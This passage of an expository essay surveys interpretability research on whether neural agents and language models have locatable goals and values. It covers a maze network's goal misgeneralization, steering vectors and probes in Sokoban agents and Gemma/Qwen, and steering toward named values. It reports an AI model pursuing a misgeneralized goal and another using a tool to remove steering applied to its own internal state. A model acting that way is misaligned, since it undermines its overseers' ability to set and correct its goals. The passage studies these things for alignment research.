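Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a navigation task might make an agent learn a location instead of the intended goal, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Di Langosco and colleagues built such a task and trained networks on 100,000 random mazes. For the network that Turner's team studied, they always put the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. That network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It has no memory, but it sees the whole maze at every step.

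When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right. In some mazes it does neither. The team's later paper, which has the same title as the post and which this section cites as Mini and colleagues, examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three features of each maze was right 82.4 percent of the time on mazes held back for testing. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese with:

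- a greater straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- more steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- a greater straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The post had also used a fourth feature, but its effect was the opposite of what the team expected. A commenter warned that correlated features can produce misleading results, and the team dropped the fourth feature after further checks.

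The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, and accuracy falls to 75.9 percent without it. In one of the post's examples, the mouse takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it won't take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. An agent that only wanted cheese would have no reason to behave this way. Shard theory predicts this behavior because the mouse earned reward only near that corner.

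The evidence is weaker for the effect that Turner proposed testing, that of the straight-line distance to the cheese. Leaving this distance out of the regression lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 points. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks, including the original, that were trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The number of steps and the distance to the corner had the expected effect in all 13. The straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

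Pursuing only "go to the top-right region" would not have earned full reward in training, because the cheese could be on any of 25 squares and the mouse still had to find it. This differs from the usual picture of goal misgeneralization, in which pursuing the wrong goal would also have earned full reward. Turner therefore thinks the network learned several goals, some of which would not maximize reward on their own. The team also admits that "get cheese" and "go to the top right" don't fully describe these goals. It had expected to find those two and at first dismissed mazes that fit neither as exceptions.

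### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere. Ten other channels also follow the cheese when someone moves it. Setting channel 55 to zero weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese slightly but reliably, with no other visible effect.

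If these channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the replacement activations came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but something else in them also affects the mouse a little.

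The contrast is smaller when averaged across all the squares in a maze. Replacing the eleven channels shifted action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. Replacing eleven other channels chosen at random shifted them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than the hypothesis implied, although averaging over every square can hide a large change at the one square where the mouse has to choose.

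The team then set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive number. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, even if the real cheese was somewhere else. To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to each target square and calculated

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the mouse makes the correct move at each of the *t* steps. On 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited one activation in each of the eleven channels. These are averages per step. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.695 means that the mouse has a 2.6 percent chance of walking straight to the target without a single wrong move, though it may still arrive after hesitating or turning back.

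Unlike reach, a path probability doesn't subtract what the unedited mouse would do. The edits raised it for targets both near the route from the mouse's starting corner to the top right and far from it, but the far targets remained harder to reach. One of the researchers roughly estimated that in the largest mazes the mouse would go to a targeted corner about 50 percent of the time if it was the top left and about 14 percent if it was the bottom right. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other circuits for seeking cheese that the team didn't find.

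### Subtracting cheese and adding a corner

The "cheese vector" is the network's activations with cheese in a maze minus its activations without it, both with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting the vector at that square therefore gives the same activations as removing the cheese. The team also subtracted it at every later step, where this match isn't guaranteed. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect didn't come just from disrupting the network.

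However, a cheese vector from one maze usually had no effect in another. It transferred only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector makes the network respond as if there were no cheese at that spot. This would also explain why adding the vector didn't make the mouse pursue cheese more, since the network was already detecting the cheese. The explanation is incomplete, because the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there in many mazes but not in all of them.

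On a 25×25 grid, a vector that works up to two squares away in each direction covers at most 25 of 625 possible cheese positions, or 4 percent. The team could compute a new vector for every maze, but would need a copy of each maze with the cheese erased. The table agent likewise needed a separate edit for each room.

A second vector depends less on where the cheese is. Turner opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze, recorded the network's activations, and subtracted its activations in the original maze. Adding this "top-right vector" during later runs drew the mouse to the corner, including in some mazes with different walls. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Turner also found that the cheese vector method worked on all the related networks that ever went out of their way for cheese.

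When Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. A small maze fills only part of the network's input image, so the vector may represent a place in the image rather than the top-right corner of the maze. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, which Turner couldn't explain. If the vector measured how much the mouse wants to reach the corner, we would expect subtracting it to make the mouse less likely to go there.

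### Motivation or belief?

The post called channel 55 of the network "cheese-seeking motivation", but the commenter behind the scalable-control proposal suspected it was only a belief. After all, a belief about the cheese's location should change when someone moves the cheese.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place, and that this place moves with the cheese if there is any. By this definition, changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is would be one way of changing the motivation. Turner added that every motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that aren't motivations, so someone who looks at them one at a time will always be tempted to ask where the motivation really is.

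Grietzer's more specific reason was that several channels mark the cheese's location but seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze. If the network kept one general record of where the cheese is, we might expect every copy of it to have similar effects.

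The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but did not withdraw the objection about complicated plans.

The commenter's description of channel 55 seems more accurate, because the edits changed where the cheese appeared to be but not how the mouse weighed cheese against the top-right corner. The unedited mouse tends to ignore cheese far from that corner. When the team copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the cheese there too. Changing an entry in the planner's map is similar, since the planner walks to a different alcove but still seeks a red ball.

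Turner is right that the mouse couldn't seek cheese without representing where the cheese is. But if everything an agent needs to pursue a goal counted as part of its motivation, the planner's map would be part of its desire for red balls. Anyone who wants to change an agent's goals needs a narrower definition of "motivation" that excludes the information the agent uses to pursue them.

Grietzer's observation is harder to dismiss. The planner has one map for everything it does, including lighting the lamps. The mouse only moves, and its different circuits may use different copies of the cheese's location. If only one circuit uses a copy, and that circuit only draws the mouse toward cheese, there may be no fact about whether the copy belongs to a belief or a motivation. Another commenter suggested looking for the point in the network where subtracting the cheese vector stops working, since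 the network might have finished processing the maze by then and begun planning its moves.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up study of the same network, found another sign that perception may be involved. In mazes like those used in training, when channel 121's activations add up to more than 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly leads up. This signal is less reliable in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the mouse uses this channel to choose its moves, it may sometimes miss the cheese because it misreads the direction, not because it prefers the corner.

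### How the four accounts fare

Revealed preference forecasts the mouse's behavior fairly well, since three facts about a maze predict most of its choices. But the mouse chooses the cheese over the corner in one maze and does the reverse in another. We can avoid calling this inconsistent only by treating cheese near the corner and cheese far from it as different options. Such fine distinctions make a consistency test easier to pass, so passing it is weaker evidence of consistent preferences.

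A utility function that scored cheese higher near the corner could summarize the same choices, but such a function is harder to find as a component of the network. The network has a "value head", an output that estimates future reward, but it doesn't feed into the output that chooses actions, so changing the estimate in a trained network wouldn't change where the mouse goes. The team found no component that scores the cheese against the corner, though it didn't identify all of the circuits involved.

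Shard theory led the team to look for goals that depend on context. The results support that idea well, but they give less support to the theory's more specific claims. The effect of straight-line distance is small, and many theories could explain an agent that learned to seek cheese mainly where it used to find it. It's also easy to describe any change in the mouse's behavior as a stronger or weaker "cheese shard". To test the theory further, researchers would have to say in advance which contexts will activate a shard and which parts of the network belong to it.

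Mini and colleagues showed that researchers can partly control where the mouse goes, but they didn't clearly show that it has values in the interventionist sense. A cheese vector from one maze has low reach and seems to work mostly by hiding the cheese. Editing channel 55 has a broader effect, but probably changes the cheese's apparent location. The top-right vector is the best candidate for a value, because it changes the mouse's destination in mazes with different walls while the mouse still finds its way along the corridors. But it might only mark a place in the image, and it works in only one direction.

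### Preferences that follow from training

Later maze experiments further support shard theory's claim that past reinforcement predicts what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young, whose agents learned to reach colored shapes, found that a second round of training on a feature strengthened its value and limited how much value new features could acquire. Their model explains this by giving each feature of an object a weight. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level.

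Suppose that level is 4, all weights start at zero and the agent learns every feature equally fast. Training it to reach red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 2 each. If it then trains on red rings, it already values them at 2 because they are red. Training adds the remaining 2 in equal parts, raising "red" to 3 and "ring" to 1. If the agent had first trained on blue crosses, red rings would have started at zero, and "red" and "ring" would each have reached 2. In the full model, the agent learns some features faster than others, and learning one can change the value of another.

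A version of the model that used only the last stage of training predicted preferences less well than the full model. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the content of an agent's training mattered more than its order.

These results also fit a utility function better than the mouse's behavior does, since a single score for each object predicted most choices between pairs. But Brown and Young averaged each preference over 100 mazes, which would hide it if an agent chose red crosses or black rings depending on which were nearby. An agent can have a stable overall ranking of objects and still respond to context as the mouse did.

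### Plans and the goals they serve

In an interview on AXRP (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that studying small game-playing networks might help show whether large language models "have a want machinery somewhere". The networks play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

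In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations for each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto the square again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. Across the whole board, these predictions often formed paths linking boxes to targets.

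The researchers then tested whether the network uses these paths. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the network takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction that pointed onto the long route where it begins. When they edited the final layer, the player took the long route and solved the level in 98.8 percent of cases. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random directions of about the same size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases, so simply disturbing the network accounts for some of the effect on the player's route, but not most of it. (Each set of 200 levels came from 25 handmade ones, which the researchers rotated and reflected.)

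These edits work much more reliably than the edits to the mouse, but they change how the player reaches its goal. An edit counted as successful only if the player still got every box onto a target. The experimenters also had to choose squares in each level by hand, so they did some of the planning themselves.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a network of the same design stores its plans directly in particular channels. A high activation at a square in one of these channels means that the player or a box will move in a certain direction from that square. When the researchers erased what 59 such channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

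They also tried to make the player take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3 percent of the time, and editing a group of channels that hold only the next move worked 99.7 percent of the time. This second group gives the most reliable control over a single move, but its channels are poor candidates for values because they don't affect where the player is ultimately heading. They resemble the table agent's stored actions.

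How this network plans suggests a better place to look. It starts path segments at the boxes and at the targets, then extends them until they meet. Filters near the start of the network respond to targets and begin the segments there. If an experimenter made those filters respond to some other kind of square, and the network then pushed boxes onto such squares in new levels, the filters would be a good candidate for part of its values. By contrast, when Taufeeque and colleagues made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, they improved the network's planning without changing its goal, and it solved a 40×40 level although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

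### Goals that a probe can read but an edit can't change

Language models can also play simple grid games, though the developer states the goal in a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square. A probe could locate that square from the model's activations to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids. The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the whole grid as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Many errors that look like a failure to pursue the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid.

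Changing these representations was much harder than reading them. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the player had moved. Replacing them at a single layer, at the tokens where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's actions changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. The barometer problem may explain this, since the probes could be reading a copy of the goal's location that the model doesn't use. The model may also store the location in several places, as the maze network does, so that changing one has little effect.

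In the same experiments, the model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves took it toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A shard theorist could say that past training created an attraction to keys, which the sight of one activates. But the model's choices are also consistent with a mistaken belief that the key would be useful.

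### Giving an agent a preference it may not have had

*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) reports that existing steering methods can fail even on a small grid with two routes to the goal. The agent had learned only to reach the goal, and the researchers wanted to make it prefer one route. They adapted these methods by contrasting activations from successful runs along each route, but the resulting directions didn't steer the agent properly. One possible reason is that agents on the two routes differ in location as well as in any preference they have. The cheese vector had a similar problem, since it captured a particular location along with the presence of cheese.

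Policy gradient steering instead calculates how to change the activations to make the desired behavior more likely, and uses that change as the steering direction. It worked on the two-route grid and on networks that play chess and football. This is a clear improvement for someone who wants to control an agent.

It is less useful for finding out what an agent already values. Training hadn't rewarded the grid agent for taking either route, so a direction that makes it prefer the left route may have created that preference. The planner's empty override slot raised the same issue. A similar test would help here, in which an experimenter removes the direction's normal contribution and checks whether the agent's original preference disappears.

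## Steering preferences and values in language models

Policy gradient steering may have given the grid agent a preference it did not have before. Language models are better for studying this problem because they reliably choose some tasks over others before anyone edits them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences from choices and found a direction in the activations that predicts them. They then tested the effects of adding and removing this direction.

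### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues studied two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks from five sources, including real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each model saw two tasks at a time, in random order, and had to choose which one to complete. This is somewhat closer to a real choice than asking a model whether it would rather have a kayak or $10. The researchers then used these choices to estimate a utility for each task with the random-utility model from *Utility Engineering*.

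They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. A linear probe converts these activations into a predicted utility:

û = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, and w, which the researchers call the preference vector, is a list of fitted numbers of the same length as x. To calculate w · x, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Adding a positive multiple of w to the activations raises the predicted utility, so the vector used to predict preferences can also be used to steer the model.

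They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000 and tested it on the last 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. Predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen.

### A preference or a topic?

A probe could reach these figures without detecting anything like a preference. Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction to harmful requests, so a probe that detected only the topic would do well. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish descriptive representations, such as representing an ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as representing it as good.

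In one test, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and used it to predict utilities for the remaining one. The correlation fell only slightly for Gemma, to 0.834, and fell to 0.872 for Qwen. The researchers also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. This probe did worse than the ones trained on Gemma and Qwen, especially on unseen topics. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics for a simpler encoder, compared with 0.82 for Gemma and 0.63 for Gemma before it was trained as an assistant.

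A better test is to change the preference and keep the task the same. When the researchers told the model in the prompt that it adores or hates cheese, the probe's scores for cheese tasks changed along with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In a subtler version, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and only one sentence differed between conditions, expressing either fascination or boredom with some subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject gained the most in the probe's score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both biographies mention the subject, so the mention alone can't explain the difference.

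One test used a persona, a character with its own preferences that a language model adopts. The prompt described a man who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic, and supplied a reply that did what was asked. They read the probe at the end of the reply. With no persona, harmful exchanges scored an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. With the text encoder, harmful exchanges still scored lower under the persona, but the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

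This suggests that Gemma represents the evil persona's preferences along the same direction as the default assistant's. But the difference reversed cleanly only in Gemma, at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, it moved toward zero without crossing it. The text encoder's scores for true and false statements also swapped when a prompt told the model to lie, so the encoder's failure to reverse under the evil persona is informative but not decisive.

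The researchers trained the preference vector only on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When Gemma took on a persona that lies compulsively, the order reversed. The vector may therefore represent something like what the current character would endorse, whether a task or a claim. An edit along such a direction might not be specific to preferences, because it could also change what the model treats as true. Testing the model's factual answers during steering would show whether it does.

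### Steering one task against another

To steer a choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the activations' average size. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, steering at layer 23 of Gemma's 62. At a strength of 0.06, the model chose the favored task about 99 percent of the time. When they reversed the sign, it chose that task about 1 percent of the time. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

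The researchers favored each task in turn, so without steering the favored task would be chosen half the time. The reach of the edit is therefore about 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 out of a possible 0.50. The exact figure is exploratory because they chose the maximum steering strength after seeing these results, partly because the model's writing became less coherent beyond it.

In the project's earlier report, steering had a much weaker effect, moving choices by about 17 percentage points even though the researchers used only pairs on which Gemma was undecided. They had taken their direction from layer 31, close to where a probe predicts preferences best. In the later experiments, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. The model's choice of task may be largely settled by layer 31.

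Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers presented the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. Copying them at every layer reversed the choice in 56.9 percent of cases. Copying them at a single layer reversed it more than half the time only between layers 28 and 34. In a follow-up, the researchers copied the activations into a prompt with two unrelated tasks. This still changed the choice about 31 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the original tasks. The activations apparently store, in part, just the position of the task the model will do, much as the table agent stores "left" or "right".

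The preference vector is more general than a stored position, but an experimenter has to choose which task it should favor in every pair, whereas they have to change the planner's target color only once. To make Gemma prefer history to mathematics, they would have to find the history task in each pair and add the vector to its words.

The vector therefore seems to carry the model's evaluation of an option, not the standard that produces the evaluation. If Gemma has anything like a utility function, these edits overwrite the scores of two options without changing how the model scores them. That would still be worth knowing, because a single direction that works for a proof, a short story and a harmful request looks more like a common scale than anything researchers found in the maze network.

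Adding the vector throughout an open conversation, instead of only at one task's words, has a different effect. Under the evil persona, another model's rating of how evil the replies were rose from 3.14 to 4.9, on a scale that starts at 1. The default assistant's rating stayed at 1.02 at every steering strength. But when asked to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, the default assistant answered 0 with strong negative steering and 12 with strong positive steering. What the vector promotes thus depends on the persona, so a developer would need to know the persona to predict the result of this edit.

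### Taking the vector away

The definition's third condition is that a locus's current setting must help produce the agent's current behavior, which excludes the planner's empty override slot. Gilg and colleagues ran the relevant test by removing the component of Gemma's activations along the preference vector at every token and having the model choose again.

Removing the vector left the model's usual choice unchanged in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering is most effective. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 percent unchanged, depending on the layer.

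Taken at face value, this means the preference vector fails the third condition. The vector can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma hardly needs it to make them. But the planner would fail a similar test if it kept a backup copy of its target color, and Gemma may well have backups. After removing the preference vector from recorded activations, the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, and it predicted the utilities of held-out tasks almost as well. They repeated this several times with little loss. The second direction they found also tracked other personas' preferences about as well as the first (median correlation 0.55 versus 0.58).

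However, only the first direction predicted preferences well on topics left out of its training. The later ones seem to depend on particular topics. Gilg and colleagues claim that one direction predicts and steers preferences, not that it is the only one that does. They suggest removing several directions together as a stronger test. If Gemma's preferences then disappeared while its other abilities survived, that group of directions would be a much better candidate for a locus than the preference vector alone.

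### Other personas and a larger model

Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. A probe trained on the assistant's preferences might predict a persona's preferences only because the two are similar, so the researchers used the correlation between the two characters' utilities as a baseline. For the evil persona, that correlation was −0.146, but the assistant's probe predicted the persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.243. Probes beat the baseline for all 42 ordered pairs of the seven characters.

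Steering with the assistant's vector also worked for every persona. On average, the chance of choosing the favored task rose from about 5 percent with negative steering to 95 percent with positive steering. Even the evil persona chose harmless tasks over harmful ones when the steering favored the harmless ones. This suggests that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, which would have pushed the evil persona toward the harmful task regardless of which task the steering favored.

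Even so, the prediction for the evil persona is weak. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in its utilities, and the project's earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same persona. The two studies read activations at slightly different places and used different sets of tasks, so the result may depend on these details.

Probes transferred less consistently when training, not a prompt, had created the persona. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist and found almost no transfer, with correlations of −0.10 from the assistant to the sadist and 0.05 in the other direction. Probes trained on each character separately reached 0.94 and 0.71. But in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters. Differences between the studies in the model, the characters or the training might explain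 the discrepancy.

Steering also failed in Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately than Gemma's, but switching from negative to positive steering changed the chance of choosing the favored task by at most 0.06 at the six layers tested. The corresponding change in Gemma was 0.94. Making the steering up to 40 times stronger didn't help much. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may weaken the effect of an edit at one layer. So far, Qwen's activations can be used to predict its choices, but nobody has shown that the probe's direction influences those choices.

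All of these experiments require access to activations, so researchers use open-weight models, which are weaker than current frontier models. The results from Qwen-3.5-122B, the largest model discussed here, are a reason not to assume that what works in Gemma will work in more capable systems.

### Changing what the model stores but not what it reads

Gilg and colleagues steered the model while it read the tasks it had to choose between. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) switched steering off before the choice to test whether a model acts on an earlier internal state when nothing in the visible text reflects it.

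"Valence" means how good or bad a state is. To find a direction for it, Berg and Kaiser used short first-person passages, 224 about positive states such as relief and 224 about negative ones such as dread. They subtracted the average activations for the negative passages from those for the positive ones, then removed patterns that also varied in neutral text.

The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. Berg and Kaiser steered it only during visits to one zone. Afterwards they switched steering off and asked it to choose a zone to continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely.

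Positive steering makes the model write happier descriptions, which are still in the conversation when it chooses. This could explain the result, since the model might pick the zone with the nicer description, as any reader would.

Berg and Kaiser could separate this effect from others because of how language models store their work. A model keeps some intermediate results for each token it has processed, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The same text can therefore have two different caches, one computed with steering and one without. For each cache, the researchers calculated

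m = ln P(steered zone) − ln P(other zone).

In an invented example, the model gives the steered zone a probability of 0.60 and the other zone 0.30 with the original cache, so m = ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. When it processes the same text again without steering, it gives both zones 0.45, so m = 0 and the stored computation accounts for the entire 0.69. If m had been 0.2 the second time, the text would account for 0.2 of the original 0.69 and the stored computation for the other 0.49.

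A second experiment ruled out any contribution from words written under steering. The model wrote all its descriptions without steering, and Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it processed the finished text to build the cache, so the text was identical across conditions within a session. The model still favored the zone with positive steering, and did so more strongly as the dose increased. Random directions had much smaller effects, centered near zero.

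The effect was robust in five of seven models. One of the exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, where Gilg and colleagues' steering worked so well. The two studies used different vectors, and Berg and Kaiser steered at layer 31, above the range Gilg and colleagues found most effective, which may partly explain the difference.

The experiment leaves open whether the model was acting on its own preferences. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visits instead. Steering also changed the model's predictions about which zone a third person would choose, even though that person had been to neither. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the stored state as a property of the zone, not as a record of how the model felt there. The edit therefore seems to change the information the model uses to plan. It marks one zone as good, and the model's existing tendency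 to choose good places leads it to choose that zone.

That existing tendency would be a better candidate for a value, and training seems to create it. Berg and Kaiser tested OLMo-2-32B at successive stages of its training. Hidden valence had almost no effect on the base model's choices and a small effect after fine-tuning on example answers. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. If experimenters could find and reverse the link between "good" and "choose", they could test whether it affects other kinds of choice.

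Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool for adjusting its own steering, without telling it what the adjustment did. The model often removed negative steering, especially at higher doses, and did so more often than it removed steering along random directions. But it did not tend to give itself positive steering. An agent that valued positive internal states in general should have done both.

### Steering toward a named value

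Researchers can also steer a model toward a value such as honesty or achievement by adding the same direction in every situation. This is more like changing the planner's target color, because nobody has to mark the right option in each case. Judging such an edit requires knowing what else should change along with the target value. For example, a model steered toward achievement might reasonably also value power more.

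The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values makes predictions of this kind. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values *k* steps apart is cos(18° × *k*), which is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

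The study assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a particular value and one that doesn't, and compared two families of steering methods. One family starts from the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer. The other searches for any direction that makes the model choose the desired answer. On held-out questions about the target value, difference-based methods made Qwen3.5-9B choose the desired answer 9.4 to 11.7 percentage points more often, and search-based methods 5.5 to 9.6 points more often. These gains correspond to reach scores of about 0.06 to 0.12.

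The researchers then steered toward each value and tested the model on the other 19. With difference-based methods, the effect tended to decline with distance from the steered value around the circle. They scored this pattern from −1 to 1, where 1 means the average effect falls at every step. On Qwen, difference-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and search-based methods between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama-3.1-8B, difference-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the search-based scores were negative.

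The paper describes good methods as raising compatible values and suppressing opposed ones, but "suppressing" is relative. Before comparing effects, the researchers subtracted the average effect of steering toward each value and the average gain on each tested value. Suppose steering toward achievement raises the share of the model's chosen answers that express dominance by 8 points and the share that express tolerance by 2 points. If the average effect across all values is 5 points, and all values are equally easy to raise, the adjusted figures are +3 and −3. Tolerance then counts as suppressed, even though the model chose tolerant answers more often.

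Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that search-based methods find shortcuts that produce the right answers without capturing the value. This is plausible because these methods accept any direction that works on their training questions. Still, Schwartz's circle describes human values, and a model could value achievement without the related values that people tend to have. The circle is useful mainly because researchers can use it to predict side effects before running the specificity test, which makes the test harder to adjust afterward.

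### Values or obedience?

A model may express a value because of its training or because a prompt tells it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether both cases involve the same internal directions. For each of ten values from Schwartz's theory, they collected responses without a system prompt and calculated an "intrinsic" vector, the difference in activations between responses that expressed the value and those that didn't. They calculated a "prompted" vector in the same way from responses to prompts that told the model to hold the value.

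The two vectors overlapped, so the researchers also made a second version of each by subtracting the part it shares with the other. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of the four vectors and gave it a standard values questionnaire. The table shows the average increase in the score for the target value.

| Vector | Questionnaire in English (6-point scale) | Questionnaire, average of five languages | Written answers in English (0–10 scale) |
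|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.74 | 1.03 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.12 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the two vectors eliminated most of the intrinsic vector's effect on the questionnaire, but the prompted vector kept more than half of its effect. The remaining part of the prompted vector was similar for all ten values, which suggests that it doesn't represent the individual values. Han and colleagues tested whether it represents following instructions. Steering along the average difference between prompted and intrinsic vectors made the model better at following an instruction about grammatical gender in translation, which is unrelated to the ten values. It didn't help with instructions that the model couldn't follow to begin with.

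A developer who steered with a "benevolence" vector made from prompted responses would therefore also increase obedience. Obedience can itself be a value under the interventionist definition, but the vector is labeled "benevolence", and good specificity checks would reveal the added obedience as a side effect. Both this direction and Gilg and colleagues' preference vector affect whether models refuse harmful requests.

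The gains in the table are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of steering. They also accepted a loss of up to five points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the edits sacrificed some competence. But vectors made from English text worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, and both kinds of vector had the intended effect on written dilemmas between competing values. An edit that only made certain English words more likely would not have transferred so well.

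### From abstract descriptions to concrete decisions

If a direction represents curiosity, it should affect what a model does when nobody mentions curiosity. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six small models with ten values, including patriotism, equality and rest. Probes trained only on abstract discussions of each value also detected it in stories that never named it, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic.

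Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' judgments about whether a story involved the value, as well as their decisions, such as whether to search for treasure or go home safely. It had no significant effect on their judgments about whether an abstract passage was about the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that steering doesn't move.

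A simpler explanation is that the abstract questions were too easy. The models already judged almost every abstract passage to be clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, and steering mainly changes judgments near the middle. For stories and decisions, the researchers had removed the cases on which the models were already nearly certain. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about differences between abstract and concrete values themselves. It also shows how much reach depends on the choice of situations, since leaving out the cases hardest to change will raise the score.

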